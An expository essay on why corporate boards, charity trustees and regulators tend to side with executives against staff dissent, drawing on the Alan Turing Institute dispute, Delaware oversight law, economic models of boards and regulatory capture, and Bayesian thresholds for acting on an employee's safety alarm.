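# Why boards, trustees and regulators side with executives against internal dissent

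## Oversight bodies, internal dissent and what has to be explained

Most organisations of any size have oversight bodies, which hold formal power to check executives. A company has a board of directors, a charity or university has a board of trustees, and regulators hold legal powers over both from outside. Internal dissent is objection by people inside an organisation to a decision or practice of its leaders. In the cases that become public, the oversight body often backs the leader. This matters at companies developing artificial intelligence, where employees may see a danger in an unreleased system before anyone outside can.

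The dispute at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, is a typical case. At the end of 2024, 93 staff signed a letter saying they lacked confidence in its leadership team, according to the BBC's *Staff fear UK's Turing AI Institute at risk of collapse*. In August 2025, a group of staff complained anonymously to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. They alleged misuse of public funds and a "toxic internal culture", and wrote that they had already raised their concerns with the leadership, including the chairman, Doug Gurr, without meaningful result. In October, the BBC's *Turing AI Institute boss denies accusations of 'toxic internal culture'* reported Gurr's reply that a third party, which he did not name, had investigated every concern and found "no substance".

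Gurr may have been right. A board that rejects a false accusation has done its job, so siding with an executive is not in itself a failure. The question is whether overseers side with executives more often than the merits of the cases warrant and, if so, why.

### What overseers can do, and what they know

| | Powers over the executive | Who appoints it | How often it meets | Main sources of information |
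|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company board | Hires, pays and dismisses the chief executive; approves the largest transactions | Shareholders, usually voting on names the board proposes | A few times a year, with committees in between | Management's papers and briefings; auditors, lawyers and other advisers |
| Board of trustees | Much the same, plus responsibility for the charity's purpose | Often the existing trustees; sometimes members, founders or funders | A few times a year, often unpaid | The chief executive's reports; accounts; occasional letters from staff |
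| Regulator | Demands information, gives advice or orders, and in serious cases imposes penalties; rarely chooses the executive | Usually ministers or other elected officials | Permanent staff, but only occasional contact with any one organisation | The organisation's own filings; inspections; complaints |

Oversight bodies have large powers but little contact with the organisations they oversee. Chancellor Allen (1996), in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, listed what the law requires a company board to authorise itself: mergers, changes in capital structure, fundamental changes in the business, the appointment and pay of the chief executive, and little else. Officers and employees further down decide the rest. Caremark was a health-care company with about 7,000 employees and ninety branches, and prosecutors had accused it of paying doctors for referring patients.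 To settle the shareholders' suit, it agreed to reform its oversight with a compliance committee of four directors, which would meet at least four times a year and report to the full board twice a year.

The same case shows how directors depend on executives for information. When a grand jury indicted Caremark in August 1994, management told the board about the indictment and explained why the contracts at issue were lawful. Ten months later, the directors approved a settlement that included a guilty plea. This is an example of information asymmetry, in which the overseer knows less than the executive and gets much of what it does know from the executive.

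Trustees are also expected both to challenge an institution's executives and to promote the institution, and the second role gives them little reason to welcome a staff letter about its failings. When the Alan Turing Institute advertised for two new trustees, it asked for people who would offer its chief executive "support and constructive challenge" and would also be "ambassadors, advocates and influencers" for the institute.

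### Forms of dissent and forms of siding

Dissent reaches an overseer in several forms, and they carry different information.

- An alarm is a report by one or a few insiders that something is dangerous, unlawful or concealed. The Turing staff's complaint to the regulator was an alarm.
- A petition is a demand or statement that many staff sign, such as the letter of the 93.
- A formal differing opinion is a written professional disagreement that an employee files under a set procedure, normally one that obliges somebody to reply.
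- A resignation costs the dissenter a job, which makes it harder to dismiss as grumbling, and it also removes the dissenter from the building.
- A threat to leave has force when the people making it are many or hard to replace. Most of OpenAI's staff made one in November 2023, though on behalf of the chief executive, whom the board had dismissed.

An alarm makes a factual claim that someone can check, whereas a petition mainly shows how widely staff hold a view, and the overseer has to guess at their motive. The Turing Institute was cutting costs during the dispute. Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute* reported that around 50 of its more than 400 employees were at risk of redundancy. A sceptical trustee could read staff protest in such a period as people defending their jobs. That may have been partly right, but the complaint about public money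 could still have been true.

Siding with the executive also takes several forms, the plainest of which is public backing. In July 2026 a parliamentary committee found the Charity Commission in contempt of parliament for trying to stop two critical ombudsman's reports from reaching the House of Commons. The responsible minister, Baroness Twycross, then said she had "full confidence" in the Commission's leaders and had been assured that its board was acting. When she said this, a senior judge was still reviewing how the Commission had handled the two complainants' cases, as Civil Society's *Whistleblowers urge minister to retract ‘premature’ backing of commission leaders* reported. The complainants came from outside the Commission, so this was not internal dissent, but a minister oversees a regulator much as a board oversees a chief executive.

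Less visibly, an overseer can do nothing, hand the complaint back to the management it concerns, or punish the dissenter (or let management do so). Inaction is the hardest of these to interpret. *Charity Commission reports on whistleblowing disclosures made between 2024 to 2025*, by the law firm Withers, summarises the regulator's responses for one year. In 210 instances the Commission made enquiries and decided that further action would not be proportionate. It gave advice or set an action plan in 84, used its powers to gather information in 8, and checked that the trustees were dealing with the matter in 3. These totals don't show how many of the 210 complaints were unfounded, how many were sound but minor, and how many the Commission should have pursued.

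### What American law asks of directors

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where two judge-made rules determine what directors risk when they back an executive.

Under the business judgment rule, courts do not review the merits of a decision that directors made in good faith and by a rational process. Allen wrote that directors who meet those conditions are not liable even if a court thinks their decision "stupid" or "egregious". He reasoned that judges and juries are poorly equipped to second-guess business decisions after the event, and that directors who feared paying for bad outcomes would turn down risks that investors with diversified holdings want companies to take. So a board that reads a petition, takes advice and then backs the chief executive is safe from liability, even if the petitioners later turn out to be right.

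The duty of oversight concerns what boards fail to do. In 1963, Delaware's Supreme Court held that directors without cause for suspicion need not run a "corporate system of espionage" to find wrongdoing. Allen read that ruling narrowly and wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure the company has a reporting system they judge adequate to bring them important information in time. Later courts treated breach of this duty as a form of bad faith. To prove a breach, a shareholder must now show that the board utterly failed to set up any such system, or had one and consciously failed to monitor it.

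The best-known application is *Marchand v. Barnhill*. In 2015 a listeria outbreak at Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice-cream maker, killed three people. Chief Justice Strine (2019) allowed a shareholder's suit to proceed because it alleged that the board had no food-safety committee, no regular process for discussing food safety and no protocol for receiving reports about it, even though ice cream was the company's only product. Haas, Sotto and colleagues, in *Board Oversight of Privacy and Cybersecurity Risk*, describe the opinion as being about "mission critical" risks and extend its lesson to data security.

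Directors seldom lose such cases, and shareholders face obstacles before anyone examines what the board did. The claim belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to bring it. A shareholder who wants to bypass the directors must show that too many of them are compromised for the board to decide impartially. On the claim against Blue Bell's managers, the lower court found seven compromised directors, one fewer than the shareholder needed, and Strine's court found the eighth. Ordinary acquaintance is not enough to show that a director is compromised. In *Marchner v. B. Riley Financial*, the court gave no weight to directors' fees, past service on the same boards or social media connections, according to Sidley's *Bad Investments, Not Bad Faith*. Delaware has since amended its statute to strengthen the presumption that directors are independent, and A&O Shearman's *Delaware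 Court Of Chancery Applies Section 144 Heightened Independence Presumption* (2026) reports that a judge applied it in June 2026.

Dechert's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Caremark Claim* explains that most corporate charters excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, though none can excuse bad faith. The shareholder therefore has to prove the directors' state of mind. The *B. Riley* court required that directors actually know of evidence of illegality and disregard it, and it treated weak forecasts and debt downgrades as signs only of business risk. A board that responds at all is in a strong position. In an opinion on McDonald's published by the Delaware Courts, the judge called repeated sexual harassment by the head of human resources "the most vibrant of red flags" but found no bad faith by the directors, because they had worked with management on new policies,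 training and outside consultants.

It took thirty years for an oversight claim of this kind to reach the end of a full trial. The trial of Blue Bell's directors ended in late March 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) described a result in the directors' favour as highly probable. Shiman (2025), in *Oversizing Caremark*, examined every Delaware case under the doctrine and found a gap between its "symbolic prominence" and its "doctrinal modesty". There are signs that the court is becoming more receptive to these claims. Reed Smith's *Delaware Court of Chancery allows another Caremark Claim to proceed* counted two that survived motions to dismiss within one month of 2025. Cadwalader's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Sustains Caremark Claims In Shareholder Derivative Action* (2025) describes one such ruling, in which the judge largely refused to dismiss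 a shareholder's suit over the bank Regions Financial. But a claim that survives a motion to dismiss is still far from succeeding, and in August 2026 the court threw out a suit against Boeing's directors. Wachtell Lipton (2026) commented on that decision that the law does not require directors to be omniscient or infallible.

The subject of the dissent matters a good deal under these rules. An allegation of illegality puts directors on notice once it reaches them, and ignoring it becomes dangerous for them. A petition against a strategy does not have this effect. Under the reasoning in *B. Riley*, a warning that a lawful product is unsafe probably has little of this effect either, and much dissent about AI safety takes that form.

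Still, the law permits boards to side with executives but does not require it. The business judgment rule would protect a board equally well if it overruled the chief executive and adopted the petition, so something else must explain why boards tend to favor executives.

### Four explanations and how to tell them apart

Capture happens when an overseer comes to serve those it oversees, through appointment, career, money, friendship or shared outlook. The eighth director at Blue Bell, W.J. Rankin, is close to a pure case. According to the complaint, Ed Kruse hired him as an administrative assistant in 1981 and made him chief financial officer five years later. Rankin joined the board in 2004, and the Kruse family led a campaign that raised more than $450,000 to name a university building after him. The board would have had to sue the chief executive, who was Ed Kruse's son. If ties like these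 cause directors to side with executives, two directors who read the same papers should vote differently depending on their ties, and better papers should make little difference to the one with the strongest ties.

If boards side with executives because they lack information, the same members should vote differently once better board papers give them the information the staff have. Blue Bell fits this account too. During a crucial period, management received warnings about food safety, but the board received no material information about them. A lack of information should also make boards defer most on technical questions, where they depend on the executive to interpret the evidence, and least where everyone can see the trouble in the accounts or the share price.

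Reputational commitment is an overseer's interest in defending an earlier choice, such as appointing or publicly backing a leader, because reversing it would reflect badly on the overseer. Baroness Twycross gave herself such an interest when she declared full confidence before the judge's review was finished. On this account, directors who joined after a chief executive was appointed should be more willing to act against that person than the colleagues who made the appointment, even if both groups have the same information and the same social ties.

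Capture and commitment lead to opposite predictions about co-opted directors, meaning those who joined the board after the current chief executive took office. Capture should make them more loyal than their colleagues, because they may owe their seats to the chief executive, while commitment should make them less loyal, because they did not choose the chief executive. Data on how these directors behave can therefore favor one explanation over the other.

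The remaining possible explanation is that executives are often right and dissenters often wrong. Executives usually see more of the organisation than any one group of staff, and staff may object to a necessary change because it hurts them. If this explains the pattern, well-informed outsiders with no ties or past commitments should mostly agree with the board, dissenters with strong evidence should regularly persuade it, and most overruled warnings should turn out to be mistaken. The other three explanations imply that boards back bad leaders more often than they abandon good ones.

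Later outcomes often don't show clearly whether a board or its internal critics were right. In November 2026 Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that a midterm review had found "positive progress" at the institute. A defender of the board could cite that, but the review cannot settle who was right in 2024, because the chief executive whose team the 93 had criticised had resigned a year earlier and the government had pressed for a new direction in the meantime.

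The explanations are also not mutually exclusive. Blue Bell's board had both a compromised director and no information, and the first problem may have helped cause the second, since directors who trust a chief executive as a friend may not ask for reports. Researchers can rarely tell the explanations apart using a single case. They need comparisons in which only one factor changes, such as when the same directors receive new information or a new director reviews an old decision.

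### The base-rate problem

All of this assumes that overseers usually back the leader, but the public record is a poor guide to how often they do. When a board listens to its staff, it may tell the chief executive to drop a plan, or arrange a departure with a polite announcement, and nobody outside hears about the dispute. Dissenters have a reason to go to a journalist, a regulator or a court if the board refuses to listen, so those disputes are more likely to become public. The steps that McDonald's directors took against harassment are on record in such detail because shareholders sued them.

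The distortion could be large. Suppose staff bring 100 objections to boards, which heed 60 and reject 40. If 2 of the heeded objections and 10 of the rejected ones become public, a newspaper reader sees boards siding with the executive in 10 of 12 cases, or 83 per cent, when the true figure is 40 per cent.

The bias can also run the other way, because frightened employees may never object, and those who object and lose may leave without making the dispute public. The Turing whistleblowers told the BBC that they spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, and others in their position presumably say nothing.

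An executive's resignation after a complaint does not necessarily mean that the board listened to its staff. Jean Innes, the Turing Institute's chief executive, resigned within weeks of the complaint to the regulator, but the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had already called for new leadership and threatened the institute's funding. Civil Society reported her departure under the headline *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025). For these reasons, a count of all complaints received, including those that led to nothing, is more useful than a much longer list of famous cases.

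## Models of overseers who depend on the executives they oversee

In economists' formal models of boards and regulators, each player acts in their own interest given what they know. The models give the exact conditions under which capture, information asymmetry and reputational commitment make backing the executive the overseer's best move. Employees are not players in any of the models below, so their dissent enters only if one treats an alarm or a petition as one of the signals that an overseer can seek out, receive or ignore.

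### Bargaining over the board's independence

*Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 1998) sets out the standard model of how a chief executive gains influence over a board. At the start, nobody knows how able the chief executive is, and the company's first results give a rough idea. The board can then hire a replacement, or keep the chief executive and negotiate over pay and over who will fill vacant board seats. Afterwards the board decides whether to gather more evidence of ability, and it dismisses the chief executive if that evidence is bad enough. Directors with close ties to the chief executive are more averse to this scrutiny, so a less independent board is less likely to undertake it.

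A further signal can only raise the chief executive's risk of dismissal, so the chief executive wants a less independent board. Good results make the chief executive hard to replace, and so provide the bargaining power to get one. *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance* (Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, 2008) explains why the board gives way on independence more readily than on pay. Directors regard their current independence as about right, so a small reduction does them little harm, whereas each extra dollar of salary costs a full dollar. Suppose that cutting independence by x percentage points costs the directors x² thousand dollars. A one-point cut then costs $1,000 and a ten-point cut costs $100,000. If the chief executive would give up $20,000 of pay for each point, both sides gain from each one-point cut up to the tenth.

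The model predicts that successful leaders come to face weaker boards, while leaders with poor results remain easy to remove. Investigating an alarm is a costly way to learn more about a leader, so boards are least likely to do it when the leader has a good record. This deference has a reasonable basis, since good results are evidence of ability. But the results may have been luck, or may have little to do with the reported danger, and a board that has bargained away its independence is less likely to find out.

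Tests of the model partly support it. Adams and colleagues report that Boone and co-authors found boards were less independent where chief executives had served longer and owned more shares, but that Baker and Gompers found no significant relation with length of service. Lee (2014), in *Board Dynamics*, fitted a model of this type to large American companies and found that differences in chief executives' ability explained less than half of the variation in board independence, and that personal ties between chief executives and directors also mattered. Celentano (2020), in *How do Independent Boards Affect Shareholder Value*, estimated that if boards had as much bargaining power as chief executives, board independence would rise by 56 per cent and monitoring would triple, but profitability would rise by only 3 per cent.

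A board may also let a doubtful decision go ahead to learn from it. Adams and colleagues describe a model by Dominguez-Martinez and co-authors in which the chief executive knows what a project is worth and the board does not. A board that blocks every doubtful project never finds out whether its chief executive is good, so accepting some losses can be worth it for the information. This is a respectable reason to overrule staff who object to a project, but it applies only if the company survives the mistake and can then use what it has learned to replace the chief executive, which would not be true of a disaster.

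### Executives who tell a demanding board less

In the bargaining model, a more independent board learns more. Adams and Ferreira (2005), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, reach the opposite result by making the board depend on the chief executive for information. The company in their model must choose one project from a very large number. The chief executive knows which group of projects is worth examining. The directors have the expertise to find the best project in that group but only have time to examine one group, so their expertise is useless if they pick the wrong one. The chief executive prefers a somewhat different project from the one that is best for shareholders, and also values making the decision.

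The board both advises the chief executive, who welcomes advice, and monitors, which in this model means trying to impose the board's own choice. Information helps it do both. An informed board gains more by taking over the decision, so it tries harder to do so, and the more independent the board, the greater this extra effort. The chief executive therefore shares information only if:

*gain from better advice ≥ extra chance of being overruled × (value of control − benefit of a better-informed decision)*

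Sharing information with the board raises the chief executive's chance of being overruled, and the increase is larger when the board is more independent. Above a certain level of independence, the chief executive tells the board nothing.

Adams and Ferreira measure independence on a scale from 0 to 1. In their formulas, the threshold is about 0.53 if the chief executive's bias is 0.05 and the value of control is 8. A board at that level learns what the chief executive knows, and it overrules the chief executive almost four times as often as a fully independent board that learns nothing. The friendlier board therefore monitors more effectively as well as giving better advice. The example shows only the direction of the effect, since even the informed board overrules the chief executive less than 1 per cent of the time. Independence also silences a chief executive with this bias only if he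 or she values control at least about fifty times as much as the expected loss from deciding without advice, although that figure depends on the cost of monitoring in the formulas.

Shareholders who understand this may deliberately elect a friendly board. An outsider who sees directors repeatedly side with a chief executive cannot tell whether the chief executive has captured them or they are preserving their access to valuable information.

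The trade-off weakens when directors have other sources of information. Adams and Ferreira's model includes the probability that only the chief executive has the crucial information. As that probability falls, a friendly board is the best choice for fewer companies. They conclude that more independence will not improve governance unless boards also get better access to information. Directors get such access when staff can raise an alarm without going through the chief executive, and they may learn what they most need to know, which is where to look. However, the model leaves out the likely response that a chief executive who knows staff write to the board may start telling the staff less.

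### Directors who wait for each other

The models so far treat the board as a single person, but directors who privately doubt a leader must also find out whether their colleagues agree. *Board effectiveness and board dissent* (Warther, 1998) models a board of two members whom management can remove. Each director receives a private signal about management's ability. A director who reveals a bad signal risks losing the seat if the other does not agree, so each has a reason to wait for the other to speak first. The board often votes unanimously for management, even though the directors may have doubts.

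*A Theory of Corporate Boards and Forced CEO Turnover* (Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu, 2012) extends the idea to boards of any size whose directors discuss the chief executive before they vote. If the board keeps a bad chief executive, each director's shares lose value or their reputation suffers. But a director who speaks against a chief executive who survives and finds out also loses something, such as renomination to the board. Directors speak honestly only if the expected penalty is small enough compared with the loss from keeping a bad chief executive.

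Suppose the five directors on a board start by thinking the chief executive equally likely to be good or bad, and each then forms a private impression that is right 70 per cent of the time. By Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu's formula, if the expected penalty is more than about 59 per cent of the loss, every director hides any doubts and votes to keep the chief executive. They do this even when all five have a bad impression, although those impressions together would make it more than 98 per cent likely that the chief executive is bad. Secret ballots do not solve the problem if the chief executive can respond by replacing the whole board.

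In the same model, bad public news makes directors more willing to act on their own doubts, partly because each thinks colleagues are more likely to do the same. Good public news has the opposite effect, so a director who would otherwise have spoken may stay silent. A petition that every director reads could work like bad news, and a run of strong sales like good news. When Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu allow a second vote later, boards whose members have little to lose from a bad leader wait until the damage is public before they act. If a hazard causes no visible loss until an accident happens, such a board would act too late.

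### What a reversal reveals about the person who chose

Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing choice because one is responsible for it. Most explanations are psychological, but Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut (1989) showed in *Escalation Errors and the Sunk Cost Effect* that a fully rational person can do the same to protect a reputation.

In their model, a manager chooses between two projects, and which one is better depends on a fact that talented managers are more likely to foresee. A manager who does not foresee it has to guess, and later learns the truth privately. If the guess was wrong, switching projects would raise expected returns by more than the switch costs. But managers who foresaw the fact never need to switch, so future employers can infer from a switch that the manager did not foresee it.

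Suppose half of all managers are talented, and that talented managers fail to foresee the fact 20 per cent of the time and the others 60 per cent. If managers always switched when they should, employers who saw a switch would lower their estimate that the manager was talented from 50 to 25 per cent. Employers who saw no switch would raise it to about 56 per cent on average. When this difference in estimates lowers future pay by more than the manager would gain by switching, the manager has an incentive to continue with a project they know is worse.

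Kanodia and colleagues identify four conditions for this result:

- Only the person who made the choice knows whether a switch is desirable.
- That information is also related to the person's talent.
- Other people infer the talent from what the person does.
- Their opinion affects the person's future opportunities.

The problem disappears if everyone can see the evidence, because switching then reveals nothing new. It also disappears if observers are already almost certain how talented the manager is. An experiment in Berg, Dickhaut and Kanodia's *The Role of Information Asymmetry in Escalation Phenomena* (2009) supports the emphasis on private information.

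Kanodia and colleagues wrote about managers and investment projects, but one can extend their reasoning to a board that appointed a leader. Suppose a confidential complaint persuades the directors that the leader is unfit. Dismissing the leader would suggest to shareholders, donors and other boards that the directors chose badly or were slow to notice, whereas keeping the leader would reveal nothing. If this reasoning holds, directors would defer most when the complaint is confidential and their own reputations are unsettled, and least when the facts are public or other people made the appointment. Kanodia and colleagues also suggest that switching late would damage a reputation more than switching early. By the same reasoning, a board that has rejected two complaints about a leader has more to lose by accepting a third than it had by accepting the first.

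The extension has weak points. Appointing a leader is a joint decision, so each director bears only part of the blame. Adams and colleagues note that companies often give a face-saving reason for a dismissal, such as the chief executive's wish to spend more time with family. Such an excuse also protects the directors. The model also treats talent purely as foresight. If observers also admire people who correct their mistakes, a prompt dismissal could improve a board's reputation.

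### Regulators who can hide what they learn

Directors usually want the company to do well, because they own shares in it or because its failure would embarrass them. Regulators have no such link, and models of regulatory capture instead concern what they report to the government above them. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) models a legislature, an agency and a regulated firm. The firm knows its own costs, the agency sometimes finds evidence of them, and the legislature sees only what the agency reports. If the firm's costs are low and the legislature doesn't know it, the firm earns excess profit. It can therefore afford to reward officials with money, future jobs or an easier working life for hiding the evidence.

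The legislature can outbid the firm for the officials' evidence. If hiding the evidence is worth $10 million to the firm, and each dollar the firm spends on favours is worth only 50 cents to officials, the legislature has to offer them more than $5 million. Alternatively, it can set rules that leave the firm less excess profit to protect. Laffont and Tirole found that the threat of capture pushes regulation towards such rules, which give firms weaker incentives to cut their costs.

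In their model, the group willing to pay the most does not necessarily capture the agency. An interest group has more power when it benefits from the legislature's ignorance, because the agency can help it simply by saying nothing. A firm that wants a hazard kept quiet therefore has an advantage over the people exposed to the hazard, who need the agency to speak. An employee who can take evidence straight to the legislature weakens the firm's position, because the agency's silence is then worth less to the firm.

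In *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, DeChiara and Schwarz (2023) study a repeated version in which the agency's experts can sometimes hide evidence and may later work for the firm. The policymaker can pay experts a bonus for reporting evidence or ban them from joining the firm.

Neither measure covers a regulator who is honest but relies on the firm's data. Gautier and Agrell, in *A Theory of Soft Capture*, consider the evidence for bribery and revolving doors scarce and inconclusive, and instead base their model on the transmission of information. The regulator must send the government a signal about the firm, but only the firm knows the truth about itself. Such an official can come to share the firm's view without receiving any favour. Caremark's directors were in much the same position when they relied on management's account of the indictment.

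### Overseers who hold no shares

Most of these models describe companies with shareholders. Adams and colleagues note that research on non-profit boards is less developed, partly because data are hard to get. Whether the models apply to a charity's trustees, or to a trust that holds power over a company without owning shares for its own benefit, depends on which of their assumptions hold in those cases.

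| Model | What fits an overseer without shares | What does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Hermalin and Weisbach | A successful leader is hard to replace and may influence who fills vacant seats | There is no profit or share price by which to judge the leader's record |
| Adams and Ferreira | Part-time members depend on the executive for information | No shareholders choose how friendly the board should be; some trusts give no advice |
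| Warther; Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu | A lone critic can lose a seat, or the goodwill of colleagues | Members lose no money if the leader fails; the executive may have no power to remove them |
| Kanodia and colleagues (extended to boards) | Members have reputations to protect | Members gain no money by correcting a mistake |
| Laffont and Tirole | Funders may see only what the trustees report, as the legislature sees only what the agency reports | There is usually no excess profit from which to pay for silence |

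In Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu's model, members who own no shares are more likely to stay silent. In the board of five, directors who each lose $100,000 by keeping a bad leader will speak as long as the expected penalty is below about $59,000. If their only loss is embarrassment worth $20,000, they fall silent once the penalty passes about $12,000. Members who care about the organisation's purpose may feel its failure as strongly as a shareholder would, but whether it has such members depends on whom it recruits. The penalty for speaking also varies. An unpaid trustee loses no fees by leaving, and a trustee whom the executive cannot remove has little to fear from speaking. Who controls reappointment therefore strongly affects whether members speak.

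The commitment model changes in a similar way when the overseer is a trustee. The manager in Kanodia and colleagues' model owns the firm, and so weighs damage to reputation against the whole gain from switching to a better project. A trustee doesn't personally gain from replacing a bad leader, so unless the trustee cares about the organization's purpose, even slight embarrassment can be enough to keep that leader in office.

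If a charity cannot offer high pay, a chief executive it badly wants to keep may bargain for sympathetic trustees instead. Hermalin and Weisbach's reasoning then applies more strongly, although the executive's bargaining power depends on a reputation that trustees cannot check against profits.

Adams and Ferreira's model poses the most problems for a trust that only appoints directors or approves a few major decisions. Executives share information with a board partly because they get advice in return, and such a trust has no advice to give. It resembles the supervisory board in a two-tier system such as Germany's, where one board advises management and another monitors it. In the model, the chief executive shares information with the advisers but not the monitors, unless the chief executive values a better-informed decision more than control. Monitors who are told nothing have to rely on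 what they can find out themselves. If their only source is the chief executive, they do not monitor at all.

### Where the remedies conflict

Reformers usually want passive boards to have more independent members. In Hermalin and Weisbach's model, such members investigate more but are hard to keep once a successful chief executive starts to bargain. A legal minimum of independent members would limit the bargaining, but Celentano estimated that minimums have only a modest effect and that directors' incentives to monitor matter more. Lee likewise found that filling a board with outsiders reduces directors' reluctance to dismiss a chief executive by less than a fifth.

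In Adams and Ferreira's model, the same reform can do harm by pushing the board past the point at which the chief executive stops sharing information. If the bargaining model describes a company, adding independent directors would lead the board to investigate more. If the information model does, and the board has passed that point, management would put less detail in its board papers and the board would intervene less.

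In Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu's model, directors who are also managers know more about the chief executive but lose more by dissenting. The best board therefore has as many of these insiders as possible, with enough outsiders to make everyone willing to vote honestly. In the commitment model, ties to the leader don't matter, and the remedy is to have complaints reviewed by people who took no part in the appointment.

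A strong board can also weaken a chief executive's reasons to work hard. In a model by Almazan and Suarez that Adams and colleagues describe, a chief executive can work hard to improve the current strategy's chances. A strong board can later use the threat of dismissal to take away the reward for that work, so the chief executive doesn't do it. A weaker board may then serve shareholders better. This is an argument against dismissing leaders whenever a better opportunity appears, but it applies much less to a board that dismisses them only for concealing a danger.

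A two-tier structure avoids some of these conflicts, because the chief executive can speak freely to advisers who cannot overrule the executive's decisions. Adams and Ferreira find that shareholders prefer two tiers when the chief executive cares a great deal about control, and a single board otherwise. But the monitors in a two-tier structure can oversee the executive only as well as their own sources of information allow.

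Information from sources other than the executive helps in more of these models than independence does. It lets a friendly board become more independent without knowing less about the company, makes an agency's silence less valuable, and frees an honest regulator from relying on the firm's data. It does less for the directors in Warther's model, who may already have enough evidence between them but are afraid to share it. They need protection from removal, or news that all of them receive at once. A confidential report to one director adds to that director's doubts but doesn't make it safer to voice them.

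## How much a petition or an alarm should change a decision

Judging whether a board sides with an executive too readily requires knowing how an overseer with no ties to the executive and no earlier choice to defend would respond to the same alarm.

Suppose a company is about to launch a product, and an engineer tells the board it is dangerous. Before the alarm, the directors put the probability of danger at 5 per cent. Delaying the launch would cost £1 million, but if the product is dangerous, delay would avert a loss of £10 million.

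### The threshold for acting

Doctors face the same kind of choice. They may treat a patient for malaria when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but will want near certainty before starting chemotherapy (*Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*). In 1975 Pauker and Kassirer turned this habit into a rule that doctors should treat if the probability of disease is above the point at which treating and not treating have the same expected value. *The threshold model revisited* sets out the algebra.

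For the board, launching has an expected loss equal to the probability of danger times 10. Delay costs 1 whether or not the danger is real. The board should therefore delay if:

*probability of danger > cost of delay ÷ loss averted*

With these figures, the threshold is 1 ÷ 10, or 10 per cent.

Bayes' rule gives the effect of the alarm on the probability. In the odds form, which Yudkowsky, So8res and Church (2016), in *Probability notation for Bayes' rule*, write out in symbols, it is:

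*prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds*

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the alarm is if the danger is real than if it is not. If engineers would raise an alarm about 40 per cent of dangerous products and 20 per cent of safe ones, the ratio is two. If the probability of danger was 5 per cent before the alarm, the odds were 1 to 19, and the alarm doubles them to 2 to 19.

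| What the board hears | Combined ratio | Odds of danger | Probability | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 1 to 19 | 5% | Launch |
| One alarm, ratio of two | 2 | 2 to 19 | 9.5% | Launch |
| One alarm, ratio of three | 3 | 3 to 19 | 13.6% | Delay |
| Two independent alarms, ratio of two each | 4 | 4 to 19 | 17.4% | Delay |
| Two alarms, the second copying the first | 2 | 2 to 19 | 9.5% | Launch |

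An alarm with a likelihood ratio of two almost doubles the probability of danger, but the board is still right to back the executive, because delay is the better choice only when the ratio exceeds about 2.1.

A board can be right to delay a launch even when the dissenter is probably wrong. With a 13.6 per cent chance that the product is unsafe, about six in seven such alarms concern safe products, so a board that always acted correctly would still delay many launches unnecessarily. A board may therefore have been wrong to overrule warnings even if most of them later proved mistaken. For the same reason, the share of employee reports that investigators substantiate cannot show by itself whether overseers listen enough.

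Silence is also evidence about whether a product is dangerous. Suppose the probability that it is dangerous starts at 5 per cent. If engineers would speak up about 40 per cent of dangerous products and 20 per cent of safe ones, their silence lowers that probability to 3.8 per cent. If they are frightened and would speak up about only 4 and 2 per cent, an alarm is still twice as likely for a dangerous product as for a safe one, but silence lowers the probability only to 4.9 per cent. A board that is reassured by a lack of complaints therefore needs to know whether its engineers are afraid to speak up.

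### Investigating before deciding

So far we have assumed that the board can only launch or delay, but it can usually investigate too. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that Pauker and Kassirer later added two thresholds for doctors who can order an imperfect test. The doctor does nothing below the lower threshold, treats at once above the upper one, and orders the test in between.

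Suppose the board can commission an outside review for 0.4 and have the result before the launch date. The review correctly classifies 90 per cent of dangerous products and 90 per cent of safe ones. The board should launch without a review if the probability of danger is below about 6 per cent, delay without one if it is above about 28 per cent, and otherwise commission the review and follow its result.

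At 9.5 per cent, the weak alarm does not yet justify a delay, but the board should now pay for the review. A bad result would raise the probability to 49 per cent, and a good one would lower it to about 1 per cent. Backing the executive without the review would be a mistake. The board should also begin with a review for the two stronger alarms in the table, if there is time for one.

An alarm that doesn't persuade directors can still lead them to review a decision. Rasmusen (1993) similarly argues that a political protest can lead a politician to study a question even if it conveys no information. But a review is worth doing only if its result could change the decision. If the directors would go ahead with the launch whatever the reviewers found, the review would only make them appear to have listened. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* applies the same principle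 to medical tests.

### Why high stakes are not enough

The threshold falls as the possible loss grows. If delay would avert a loss of 1,000 instead of 10, the threshold is 0.1 per cent, and a board that already puts the chance of that loss at 5 per cent should delay even if nobody has complained. Fortune (2026) reported that the typical machine-learning researcher in a 2022 survey put a 5 per cent chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe. Anyone who accepts a figure like that for a particular decision has reason to be cautious even without dissent.

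But this reasoning has no natural limit. If the directors thought the probability of danger was only 0.05 per cent, an alarm with a ratio of three would raise it to about 0.15 per cent and stop the launch. An employee who wanted to stop something even less likely to be dangerous would only have to describe a larger catastrophe.

The board has to assess the claimed size of the loss. Greater catastrophes are usually less probable, so when an employee warns of one, the board should often lower its prior probability as well as its threshold for acting. The board's own behaviour also affects the likelihood ratio, which is the rate of alarms about dangerous products divided by the rate about safe ones. If everyone knows that the word "catastrophe" stops a launch, people who dislike a product for other reasons will use it. If employees then raised alarms about 90 per cent of dangerous products and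 85 per cent of safe ones, the ratio would fall from two to less than 1.1.

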